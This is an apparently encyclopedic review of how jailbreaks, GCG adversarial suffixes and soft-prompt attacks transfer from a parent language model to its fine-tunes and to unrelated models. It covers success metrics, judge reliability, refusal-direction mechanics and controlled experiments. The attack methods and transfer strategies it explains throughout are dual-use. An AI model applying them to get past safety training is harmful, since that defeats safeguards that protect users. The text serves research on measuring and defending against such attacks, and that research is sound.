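# Transfer of adversarial attacks between language models that share base weights or training data

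## What transfer means and which models count as relatives

An attack transfers when an input that defeats one model's safeguards also defeats another's. Andy Zou and colleagues made the effect well known in 2023 with machine-generated strings that worked on models other than those used to optimise them. Transfer matters because few organisations train a large model from scratch. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the prevailing practice is to take a model another company has released and train it further for a particular job, so many products can be built on one released model. If attacks on the released model also work on those products, a flaw in it resembles a flaw in a software library that many programs include. Whether they do has to be tested, and the results depend a good deal on what a study counts as an attack, a related model and a success.

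### Refusals and jailbreaks

A developer first trains a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the next stage, post-training, the developer turns it into a chat model by training it on example dialogues and then on preferences between alternative answers. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes safety training as fine-tuning, preference optimisation or a mixture of the two. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data.

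A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. The attacker wraps the request in role-play or fiction, argues for it, or translates it into a language with little text online. Attackers find others by automated search. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, usually gibberish to a human reader, that an optimisation program adds to a request to make compliance likelier. The best-known program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its answer with words of agreement, on the assumption that the model will then go on to comply. The search uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output, so the attacker needs a copy of the model.

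An attack is transferable if it works on models other than the one the attacker used to find it, and universal if it works for many different requests on one model. The literature often uses "transfer" for both. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, call them inter-model and intra-model transfer. It is useful to separate the two because how well a suffix works across requests on its own model does not directly measure how well it works on other models. Even within one model, Ball and colleagues found suffixes that failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

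### Degrees of kinship

A parent model is the released model a developer starts from. A derived model is what the developer makes from it. The derived model starts with the parent's weights, the numerical values set during training, and how much they change depends on the method.

Quantisation changes the parent model least. It stores the same weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Snider and Virgil's Lemma models, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, include 4-bit and 8-bit copies of their fine-tune of Gemma 4, a chat model from Google. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to work alongside the parent's weights, which stay unchanged. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the common LoRA method to train an adapter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers can keep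 an adapter in a separate file or merge it into the parent. Thinking Machines' function *tinker_cookbook.weights.build_hf_model* merges the two and writes out a complete model. A full fine-tune can change all of the parent's weights. Tan and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K, a collection of mathematics problems.

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, which passes on behaviour without passing on weights. Angell and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 7B on answers that Llama-3.1 8B had given to about 52,000 harmless instructions. The resulting model is related to Qwen through its weights and to Llama through imitation, so researchers studying related models have to specify which relationship they mean.

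Models in the same family are more distant relatives. They share a developer and a name, and probably much of their training data, but not their weights. Qwen-2.5 7B and Qwen-2.5 14B, for example, differ in size, so neither can be a plain fine-tune of the other. Llama-3.1 70B and Llama-3.3 70B are the same size, so one could be a fine-tune of the other, but you can't tell from the names.

Llama 3.2 and Qwen-2.5 can serve as an unrelated pair because they have different developers and no known common ancestor, though their training text may well overlap. In experiments by Ball and colleagues, attacks still transferred between them. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two to break, worked better on Qwen-2.5 than suffixes found on Qwen-2.5 did on Llama 3.2. Evidence that shared ancestry helps attacks transfer therefore has to show that they pass from parent to child more often than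 between unrelated models, after allowing for how easy each target is to break.

Researchers who want to study published models by ancestry depend mostly on what the makers declare. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recognises four relations between a model and its base (adapter, merge, quantised copy and fine-tune), and the site infers the relation if the maker does not state it. A merge combines the weights of several models and so has several parents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, an analysis of 1.86 million models on the site, found large family trees of very uneven size and shape. These trees also contain mistakes, such as a fine-tune that Snider and Virgil labelled as a quantised copy and later corrected. The number of similar errors that remain uncorrected is unknown.

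The word "pretrained" causes more confusion than any of these labels. It usually means the raw text predictor, before any post-training. Tan and colleagues use it for the released parent, which in their experiments is always a chat model with safety training, such as Llama-2-7b-chat or Gemma-7b-it. Huang and colleagues likewise call Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct their base model. The difference matters because a raw predictor has no trained refusals for a jailbreak to defeat. When an attack transfers from Llama-2-7b-chat to a fine-tune of it, both models carry the safety training Meta gave the parent, so the result shows how a fine-tune inherits that training and its gaps. It is much weaker evidence about whether attacks transfer between models from two companies that start from the same raw predictor and each add their own safety training.

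### Success rates

The basic measure is the attack success rate. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the attack prompts, $f(x_i)$ a model's answer to one of them, and $J$ a judge that gives 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{ASR}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f(x_i)\big).$$

For transfer there are two models, the source $f_s$, on which the attacker found the prompts, and the target $f_t$. Tan and colleagues define the transfer success rate as the share of prompts that succeed on both:

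$$\text{TSR}(f_s \to f_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f_s(x_i)\big)\cdot J\big(f_t(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose a researcher prepares 100 prompts on the source, of which 60 succeed there and 24 succeed on both models. The joint rate, which is the TSR in the formula, is 24%. The conditional rate, the share of working attacks that carry over, is 24 out of 60, or 40%. If six more prompts fail on the source but work on the target, the target's attack success rate is 30%. A paper could report any of these three figures as its transfer rate.

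The joint rate cannot exceed the success rate on the source, so a better optimiser raises it even if the two models are no more alike. If 90 of 100 prompts succeed on the source instead of 60, and 40% still carry over to the target, the joint rate rises from 24% to 36%. Angell and colleagues found that the prompts that break the source most thoroughly are also more likely to break the target, so the conditional rate removes only part of this effect.

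Neither rate means much without a baseline, because some derived models hardly refuse at all. Dolphin, for example, is a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B whose makers trained out the safety behaviour. When an attack succeeds on such a model, that doesn't show transfer, because the plain request would have succeeded too. For this reason, Ball and colleagues leave out of their transfer maps any request that the model answers without a suffix.

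The number of attempts per request also varies from paper to paper, and it can affect the success rate more than any other difference between them. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and GCG 31%. The first method had drawn 392 answers per request and kept the best, while GCG had drawn one. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds about 98% of the time. The same paper reports an 83% success rate for harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak at all, counting the best of 50 answers at a setting that makes answers highly random.

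Transfer studies also make these choices differently. Angell and colleagues draw ten answers per prompt, average the scores to measure an attack's strength on the source, and use the highest score to decide whether it succeeded on the target. Ball and colleagues compute a success rate for each suffix over many requests, which measures universality. Studies also use different sets of harmful requests, some of them barely harmful. Because of these differences, a 40% success rate in one paper and 25% in another cannot show which pair of models is closer. Comparisons within a single study that uses the same prompts, attempts and judge for related and unrelated models are far more informative.

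### Who decides that an attack worked

The $J$ in the formulas is usually a program. The cheapest kind searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and declares success if it finds none. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, checked this method against human graders on 1,361 answers, with scores running from 0 to 1. Phrase-matching scored answers 0.48 too high on average. It also ranked the 17 jailbreaks under test in something closer to the reverse of the human order than to the order itself. Their own judge asks a language model whether the answer refuses, and how specific and convincing it is:

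$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other ratings run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. A rambling answer that stops short of refusing scores close to 0. The average bias relative to the human graders fell to 0.01.

Two years on, many answers that don't refuse a request still don't help with it. Mu (2026) tested six judges in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, using material that included 330 GPT-4o mini answers. Huang and colleagues had collected these after discarding answers with refusal phrases. Human graders had accepted 73 of the 330, or 22%, but a judge that looked only for refusal phrases would have counted them all. More elaborate judges also make mistakes. About a third of the successes reported by JailbreakBench's widely used judge were false. The best of the six, which splits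 each request into sub-questions and grades the answer to each, agreed with the humans 95% of the time.

A bad judge of attack success can make an attack appear to transfer between models when it did not. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into Zulu, Hmong and two other languages with little online text. By phrase-matching, the attack succeeded on 46 requests with Llama 2-7B and all 50 with Vicuna-7B, a joint rate of 92%. A language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria accepted one answer from Llama 2 and three from Vicuna, so the joint rate can be at most 2%. In a sample of 50 of Vicuna's answers, 31 only translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues had not validated their grader against people, but the gap is too large to depend on the grader's exact calibration.

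A judge can also make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other because it undercounts failures on the first and overcounts them on the second. A parent model and its fine-tune may write in similar styles and so lead a judge to make the same mistakes on both, which would make their vulnerabilities look more alike than they are.

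*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses phrase-matching as its primary measure, with a list of 30 refusal phrases, though it also reports results from a language-model judge. The studies most relevant to kinship between models grade the content of responses instead. Tan and colleagues use a classifier from the HarmBench project, Angell and colleagues use the StrongREJECT judge, and Ball and colleagues use a prompted Llama 3 model whose verdicts matched human ones in 98.65% of the cases they checked.

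### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has the target's weights has white-box access and does not need transfer, because the optimiser can run directly on the target. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers, but can still refine an attack by trial and error. In what Tan and colleagues call the no-box setting, the attacker gets no response from the target until the attack itself, and must either use a framing that works on many models or practise on another model.

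The kinship question is about a version of that last case in which the attacker practises on the target's parent. Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker has the parent's weights and knows that the target was fine-tuned from it, but knows nothing of the private fine-tuning data and cannot query the target. The attacker may also fine-tune the parent on unrelated tasks to produce stand-ins for the target. Real attackers can often query the target, because anyone can send a few questions to a public product. In Angell and colleagues' attack, the attacker collects the target's answers to harmless questions and distils a substitute from them. However, real attackers may not know the parent. A developer who lists a base model on Hugging Face reveals it, but a company that sells access through a website need not say what its product is built on.

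## Why an attack on one model could work on another

An attacker who develops an attack on a parent model relies on the derived model responding to the same input in much the same way. Some possible explanations of this similarity depend on shared weights and others only on shared training data, so they differ on which related models should be at risk. The older explanations come from work on image classifiers and need adjusting before they apply to a chat model's refusals.

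### Small changes to the weights

If fine-tuning changes the parent's weights only slightly, the derived model should respond to most inputs, including most attacks, as the parent does. This is a general approximation, not a finding about jailbreaks.

Let $m(x,\theta)$ be the margin by which an attack prompt $x$ succeeds on a model with weights $\theta$, measured as the log-odds that the model complies rather than refuses. A margin of zero means an even chance, and a positive margin means that compliance is the likelier outcome. Fine-tuning adds a shift $d$ to the weights. If the shift is small,

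$$m(x,\theta+d) \approx m(x,\theta) + \nabla_\theta m(x,\theta)\cdot d.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta m$ gives how much the margin changes when each weight changes slightly, and its dot product with $d$ adds up the effects of all the weight changes from fine-tuning. Suppose that sum is −1.5 for two attacks. An attack with a margin of 2.0 on the parent has a margin of 0.5 on the derived model, while one with a margin of 0.3 falls to −1.2. As probabilities, the stronger attack drops from 88% to 62% and the weaker one from 57% to 23%.

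On this argument, strong attacks should transfer best, especially to lightly fine-tuned models. Quantisation changes the weights least, so it should defeat few attacks except those that barely worked on the parent. The direction of the shift also matters. Long training on mathematics could move many weights and leave the margin of a given jailbreak almost unchanged, whereas brief training on refusing similar jailbreaks could cut it sharply. If fine-tuning weakens the parent's refusals, some attacks that failed on the parent will work on the derived model, and the joint success rate will not count them.

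Scoring only the best of several answers can hide a loss of margin. The weak attack succeeds 23% of the time, but it has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A study could therefore report that the attack transferred even though fine-tuning had made the model much more likely to refuse than comply.

The closest support in the literature comes from classifiers. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes it as widely acknowledged that an attack transfers better if the source classifier gets it wrong with high confidence than if the attack only just crosses the decision boundary. Similarly, Angell and colleagues found that the strongest jailbreaks on a source language model are the most likely to work on the target. Neither result isolates the effect of fine-tuning, and the approximation may fail when fine-tuning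 changes the weights a lot.

### What separately trained classifiers have in common

Attacks also transfer between models that have no weights in common. Researchers first studied this with adversarial examples, which are inputs such as photographs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Demontis and colleagues worked out how much of an attack's effect should carry over. Let $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ be the losses of the source and the target on an input, where a higher loss means a worse answer. If the attacker may change the input by at most a distance $\varepsilon$, the most damaging small change for the source follows the gradient of $\ell_s$ with respect to the input. Applied to the target, that same change raises the loss by about

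$$\Delta \ell_t \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell_t\rVert\,\cos\alpha, \qquad \cos\alpha = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_s\cdot\nabla_x \ell_t}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell_s\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell_t\rVert}.$$

The cosine, called gradient alignment, measures whether the changes that harm the source also harm the target. At 0.9, the transferred attack does 90% of the damage that an attack computed directly on the target would do; at 0 it does none. The other factor, $\lVert\nabla_x \ell_t\rVert$, is the target's sensitivity to small changes. Alignment is the same in both directions, but the two models can differ in sensitivity, so attacks can transfer easily from a less sensitive model to a more sensitive one and seldom in the other direction. Ball and colleagues' suffixes showed this asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen-2.5.

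To test the formula, Demontis and colleagues trained several kinds of classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the sources on a different 5,900, and the attacker never queried the target. Better-aligned pairs produced more similar attacks, which kept more of their effect when transferred. Sources trained on only a fifth of their images did about as well. The main results held when the team repeated the experiment on Android malware detectors. For these small classifiers, an attacker needed only some data resembling the target's training data.

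Why the gradients of separately trained models should line up is a further question. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered it by looking at the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of −1 or +1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

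$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation is left after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label well on ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, so classifiers trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features. A change that reverses those features in one classifier then reverses them in the others.

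Their main experiment showed that such features exist and carry real information. They took the photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, altered each one imperceptibly until a trained classifier assigned it to some other class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new data set looks mislabelled throughout. A new classifier trained only on it still reached 63.3% accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 95.3% for one trained normally. In a stricter version, the visible content of every training image pointed consistently to the wrong class, and accuracy was still 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

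Ilyas and colleagues then linked these features to transfer. They trained five other network designs on the stricter data set, which they had built with a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also the ones on which ResNet-50's adversarial examples worked most often. Five designs is a small sample, and a network that resembles ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for reasons other than the data. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran had built some that did not transfer, and a new classifier learned nothing useful from them. This fits their account of transfer but shows that not every attack works through shared features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so they may be less alien to people than they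 seem.

If this explanation carries over to language models, shared training data are enough for attacks to transfer. Two developers who train on much the same text would produce models with overlapping weaknesses, and distillation would pass weaknesses from teacher to student, because the student trains on the teacher's answers. The explanation may not carry over, for two reasons. First, the formula for gradient alignment is reliable only for small changes or nearly linear models, and adding a twenty-token suffix to a one-sentence request is not a small change. Second, a jailbreak has to get past refusals, which developers often train with their own data, so overlap in pretraining text might matter much less for jailbreaks than overlap in safety data.

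### Attacks on text and attacks on internal activations

Text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, but two earlier studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that read both images and text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to where an attack enters the model. An attack on the input can transfer because every model receives the same input. An attack on a model's internal representation, the list of numbers it turns the input into, transfers only if the other model arranges those numbers in the same way.

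They prove this for a simplified case. Suppose a network computes $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of the input and $w$ a set of weights that reads out the answer. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the read-out $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so the two networks give the same answer to every input, and any attack on the input does identical harm to both. If the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the representation, the output of the first network changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and that of the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. When $Q$ is a random rotation, the second change is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. For the best attack of a given length, its average size relative to the first is about

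$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

where $H$ is the number of dimensions. At 4,096 dimensions, the width of several of the models they tested, that comes to 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues tested transfer between chat models using soft prompts. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that takes the place of the vectors for ordinary tokens. An optimiser can set these vectors to values that match no word, so users can't type a soft prompt into a product. The researchers optimised prompts of 80 vectors on one model to make it comply with harmful requests, then put the same vectors in front of requests to other models. The vectors fit only models of the same width, so they sorted eight models into three groups by width. One group contained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Mistral-7B and Qwen3 8B. They repeated each attack five times from different random starting points. Prompts that worked on the model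 they were optimised on did almost nothing to the other models in the group. The researchers acknowledge that the optimisation was unstable, and its results varied a good deal between runs.

In a companion test, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture on the same photographs, varying only the random seed. Attacks on the pixels transferred between the classifiers, but attacks on the internal layers mostly failed, except for a few on the first layer. Training on identical data therefore did not give the classifiers matching internal coordinates.

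Models fine-tuned from the same parent do have matching coordinates. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different data sets for up to 800 steps each, saving a copy every 200 steps, which gave 13 related models including the parent. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, and many worked as well on the relatives as on their source. On 100 passages of web text, the average cosine similarity between the internal activations of any two of the 13 was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 between independently developed models. Eight hundred steps is a fairly short fine-tune, so the result does not show how long the match would survive heavier training. Image attacks also transferred when the team optimised them at a point inside the model where the underlying language models already had similar representations.

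A second measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of distances among one model's representations with the pattern in another, ignoring any rotation. It was above 0.99 for the 13 relatives, but it also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. Two models can therefore place the same inputs near the same neighbours and still not be vulnerable to each other's soft prompts. The pattern of neighbours may matter more for text attacks, since *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) finds that jailbreaks transfer more strongly between models with more similar representations.

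The proof is weaker evidence about text jailbreaks than about soft prompts, because it assumes two networks that give the same answer to every input. Real chat models answer some inputs differently, and a text attack may exploit those inputs. An adversarial suffix is text, but an optimiser chose it using one model's gradients, so it could behave partly like an attack on that model's internals.

### Movement along the refusal direction

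In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in their internal activations. To locate it, a researcher averages a model's activations over many harmful requests, does the same for harmless ones, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Adding $v$ to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Ball and colleagues used this direction to ask which suffixes transfer. Their main quantity, the suffix push, is the distance a suffix $j$ moves the activations for a request $i$ back along the refusal direction:

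$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i\cdot v - a_{ij}\cdot v,$$

where $a_i$ are the activations for the bare request and $a_{ij}$ those for the request with the suffix. They also measured how strongly the bare request activates the refusal direction, how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to it, and how similar two requests are in meaning.

For each of four chat models (Qwen-2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.2 1B), Ball and colleagues used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of success change when one quantity rises by a standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. How strongly a suffix pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction had a clear positive effect in all four models, multiplying the odds by about 21 in Qwen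 and about 3 in Llama 3.2. In Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2, requests that strongly activated the refusal direction were harder to break. Shifts at right angles to that direction had smaller effects, which were positive in two models and negative in the other two. Similarity of meaning between requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success.

These figures describe transfer between requests within one model. Between models, the evidence is limited to Llama 3.2 and Qwen. For suffixes from Llama 3.2 tested on Qwen, the push again predicted success, multiplying the odds by nearly 4, and the other effects resembled those within Qwen. In the opposite direction, there were too few successes for the regression to show any significant effects.

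The correlation could arise simply because anything that makes a model comply also reduces activity along the refusal direction. To test for a causal role, Ball and colleagues changed the GCG optimiser so that it also rewarded suffixes for reducing this activity. On 20 requests, the share of suffixes for Llama 3.2 that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below the original rate at the two highest settings. Rewording requests so that they activated the refusal direction less also helped the attacks, though the correlations were weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2). The refusal direction seems to play a part, but using it to guide attacks improves them only a little.

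Ball and colleagues did not test a parent model and its fine-tune, but if their account is right, an attack should survive fine-tuning as long as the derived model keeps the parent's refusal direction and the suffix still pushes activations away from it. Gupta and colleagues' measurements make that plausible for short fine-tunes, whose activations stay close to the parent's. Unrelated models could also share the weakness if their safety training produced refusals that the same text suppresses, even if each model has its own refusal direction.

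### Suffixes that fit their source too closely

A good explanation of transfer also has to account for the many attacks that fail on other models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that the optimiser overfits to the source model. It adjusts a long suffix until the attack works on that model, and by then the suffix depends on interactions between its tokens that are specific to that model's weights.

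One study measured a model's attention by asking it to complete a sentence about the intent of a request while deleting the input tokens one at a time. The more the answer changes when a token is removed, the larger that token's share of the influence. In an example with one harmful request, a suffix built on Llama-2-7B-Chat held 63% of the influence on that model, and the words that revealed the request's purpose had about as little influence as filler words. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the same suffix held only 35%, the share of the revealing words was about twice as large, and the model refused. Swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its share on the 7B model from 63% to 40%, which suggests that it depended on the exact order of its tokens.

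Transfer rates in the same study vary widely with the target. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 1.4% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat and 92.3% of requests to Vicuna 13B. Both percentages come from phrase-matching, which can badly inflate success on Vicuna. But the gap was also wide when a language model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, with averages of 1.05 and 3.23. The two Llama models have the same developer and generation, so belonging to the same family did not help these suffixes transfer. Vicuna is easy to break, and Ball and colleagues found that it answers some harmful requests with no suffix.

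Lin and colleagues compared the suffixes with PAIR, a method in which a language model rewrites a request in ordinary prose. Measured by phrase-matching, PAIR's prompts succeeded far more often than the suffixes on Llama-2-13B-Chat, at 56.2%. But the average harmfulness of the answers was only 1.52, so many of those successes were probably replies that neither refused nor helped. On Vicuna, the suffixes drew more harmful answers than PAIR did. The claim that fluent attacks transfer better therefore rests partly on phrase-matching, which is a weak judge of success. Lin and colleagues say that a full theory of jailbreak transfer is still missing.

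Demontis and colleagues had described something similar in classifiers. A complex source model has an irregular loss, so an attack can end at a local dip or peak that disappears when the same kind of model is trained on a fresh sample of data. They measured this by how much the loss varied across models trained on different samples, and found that test-time attacks transferred better from simpler source models with less variable losses.

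### Where the explanations make different predictions

Almost every explanation of transfer predicts that an attack found on a parent model will work on its fine-tune, so that result alone cannot distinguish between them. It is more informative to also test the fine-tune against attacks found on a model with the same training data but different weights, and on an unrelated model. If transfer depends on shared weights, the parent's attacks should work clearly better than both. If shared features in the data are enough, attacks from the model with the same data should work about as well as the parent's. Distillation allows a sharper version of this test because it passes on behaviour but not weights.

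How well an attack transfers should also depend on its type. Soft prompts ought to work on fine-tunes of the same parent but hardly at all on other models. If optimised suffixes overfit to the parent, they should also transfer much better to its fine-tunes than to unrelated models, because the peculiarities they exploit probably survive light fine-tuning but are missing from the others. Fluent jailbreaks, which depend on what the words mean, should lose much less effectiveness between unrelated models.

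If the margin argument is right, fine-tuning should stop weak inherited attacks before strong ones, and the amount of training should matter less than whether it affects refusals. A long fine-tune on harmless data might therefore leave the parent's jailbreaks working, while a short one aimed at refusals might stop many of them. A study that varies only the number of training steps would not detect this difference.

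The margin argument and the overfitting account conflict most directly over the effect of optimising an attack further on the parent model. More optimisation gives the attack a larger margin on the parent, which should help it survive fine-tuning. It may also make the attack more specific to the parent's weights, which should hurt it on models from other developers. If both effects are real, further optimisation would make the attack succeed more often on the parent's fine-tunes and less often on unrelated models.

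## Experiments on text models fine-tuned from a known parent

In December 2025, Tan and colleagues published a controlled test of whether chat models inherit weaknesses from their parent models, and they have since extended it from four parents to eight. They describe the question as largely unexplored until then. Much of the controlled evidence therefore comes from this one team.

Work on classifiers had already suggested that fine-tuned models can inherit their parent's weaknesses. In 2020 Yinghua Zhang and colleagues showed that attacks made on a pretrained image model transfer better to its fine-tunes than attacks made on other models do. In 2022 Lei Xu and colleagues searched a pretrained language model for triggers, short strings of words that mislead a text classifier. The triggers misled classifiers that the team had built from that model by prompt-based learning, in which the developer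 phrases the task as a sentence with a gap and trains the model to fill it. Classifiers that the team had fine-tuned conventionally did not share the weakness, so transfer also depended on how the developer had adapted the shared weights. A chat model that a company trains on further dialogues is closer to the prompt-based case, because it still predicts the next token, as its parent did.

### Forty derived models

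Tan and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Gemma-7B and Baichuan2-7B) separately on each of five data sets, producing 40 derived models. Two of the data sets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain general instructions, two contain programming tasks, and the fifth, GSM8K, contains math problems. The data sets have 8,000 to 80,000 examples, and each run made one pass through its data set. The fine-tuning was light, taking about 45 minutes on eight high-end GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter model.

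For each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, the researchers used GCG to find a suffix that worked on the parent, then tried the resulting prompts on the five derived models without querying them first. For comparison, they also ran GCG directly on each derived model, as an attacker with its weights could.

Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 24.4% of requests to its fine-tunes, compared with 47.4% for suffixes made on the fine-tunes themselves. The figures were 9.4% and 29.6% for Llama-2-13B, and 39.6% and 70.2% for Baichuan2. The researchers repeated the experiment with requests from HarmBench. The table gives those results in per cent, with the rates on derived models averaged over the five fine-tunes of each parent. The last column, the conditional rate, is the third column of figures divided by the first.

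| Parent | Suffixes made and tried on the parent | Made on the derived model | Made on the parent, tried on the derived model | Made on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, tried on the derived model | Parent's successes that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47 | 48.8 | 25.0 | 38.4 | 53 |
| Llama-2-13B | 28 | 27.2 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68 | 70.0 | 24.2 | 2.2 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 63 | 64.6 | 25.2 | 23.6 | 40 |
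| Qwen-7B | 56 | 57.0 | 17.0 | 10.8 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63 | 62.0 | 31.0 | 3.0 | 49 |
| Gemma-7B | 41 | 41.8 | 16.2 | 10.8 | 40 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70 | 68.6 | 40.8 | 21.4 | 58 |

Across the eight parents, suffixes made on the parent succeed on its fine-tunes 30% to 59% as often as suffixes made on the fine-tunes themselves. The conditional rates fall in almost the same range, because GCG breaks each parent about as often as it breaks its fine-tunes. Fine-tuning changed which strings broke the models but left them about as easy to break. For most parents, more than half of the suffixes that worked on the parent stopped working after a single pass through an ordinary data set, as the overfitting account predicts.

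These rates are less precise than the decimals suggest. With 100 requests, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way for a rate of 24%, and averaging over five derived models helps little because all five receive the same prompts. The first version of the paper also includes a separate batch of 250 AdvBench requests for four of the parents, with the same attack settings. For Llama-2-7B, an average of 30% of suffixes transferred in that batch, compared with 24% on the main 100 requests. The corresponding rates were 23% and 12% for Llama-3-8B, 39% and 23% for DeepSeek, and 23% and 13% for Gemma.

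The conditional rate is even less certain because it also depends on the parent's own rate. For Llama-2-7B on AdvBench, Tan and colleagues reported a parent rate of 35% in the first version of their paper and 45% in the revised one, while the transfer rate stayed the same. The share of attacks that carried over therefore fell from 70% to 54%. "About half" is a fair estimate for plain suffixes, but the true figure for a given parent could be well above or below it.

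### Suffixes made on other models

As a baseline, Tan and colleagues also tested the suffixes made on each parent against fine-tunes of the other parents. Suffixes from a fine-tune's own parent consistently worked best, and those from other parents did substantially worse.

They also tested an ensemble attack, using GCG to find one suffix that works on both Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. Vicuna is itself fine-tuned from the Llama 2 base model. On AdvBench, these suffixes succeeded on 40.2% of requests to fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B but only 0.6% of requests to fine-tunes of Llama-2-13B. As in Lin and colleagues' tests, suffixes seldom transferred from the 7B model to the 13B model. This is some of the clearest evidence that inherited vulnerability depends more on shared weights than on model family.

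Suffixes made on the ensemble also worked more often on Llama-2-7B's fine-tunes than suffixes made on Llama-2-7B alone (40.2% against 24.4%). This may be because a suffix that has to work on two models cannot rely too heavily on the peculiarities of either. Scoring could explain a small part of the gap, since the rate for inherited suffixes counts only prompts that also worked on the parent, while the ensemble's rate probably counts any success on the derived model. The first version of the paper gives both measures for inherited suffixes, and they differ by at most 1.2 points.

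Using the right parent helps much less against some targets than others. On DeepSeek's fine-tunes, the ensemble succeeded on 23.6% of HarmBench requests, nearly as many as suffixes made on DeepSeek itself (25.2%). On fine-tunes of Qwen2.5, suffixes made on the parent succeeded about ten times as often as the ensemble (31.0% against 3.0%). DeepSeek is easy to break by several methods. AutoDAN, which evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded on every AdvBench request to it, so an attacker may gain little from studying its peculiarities.

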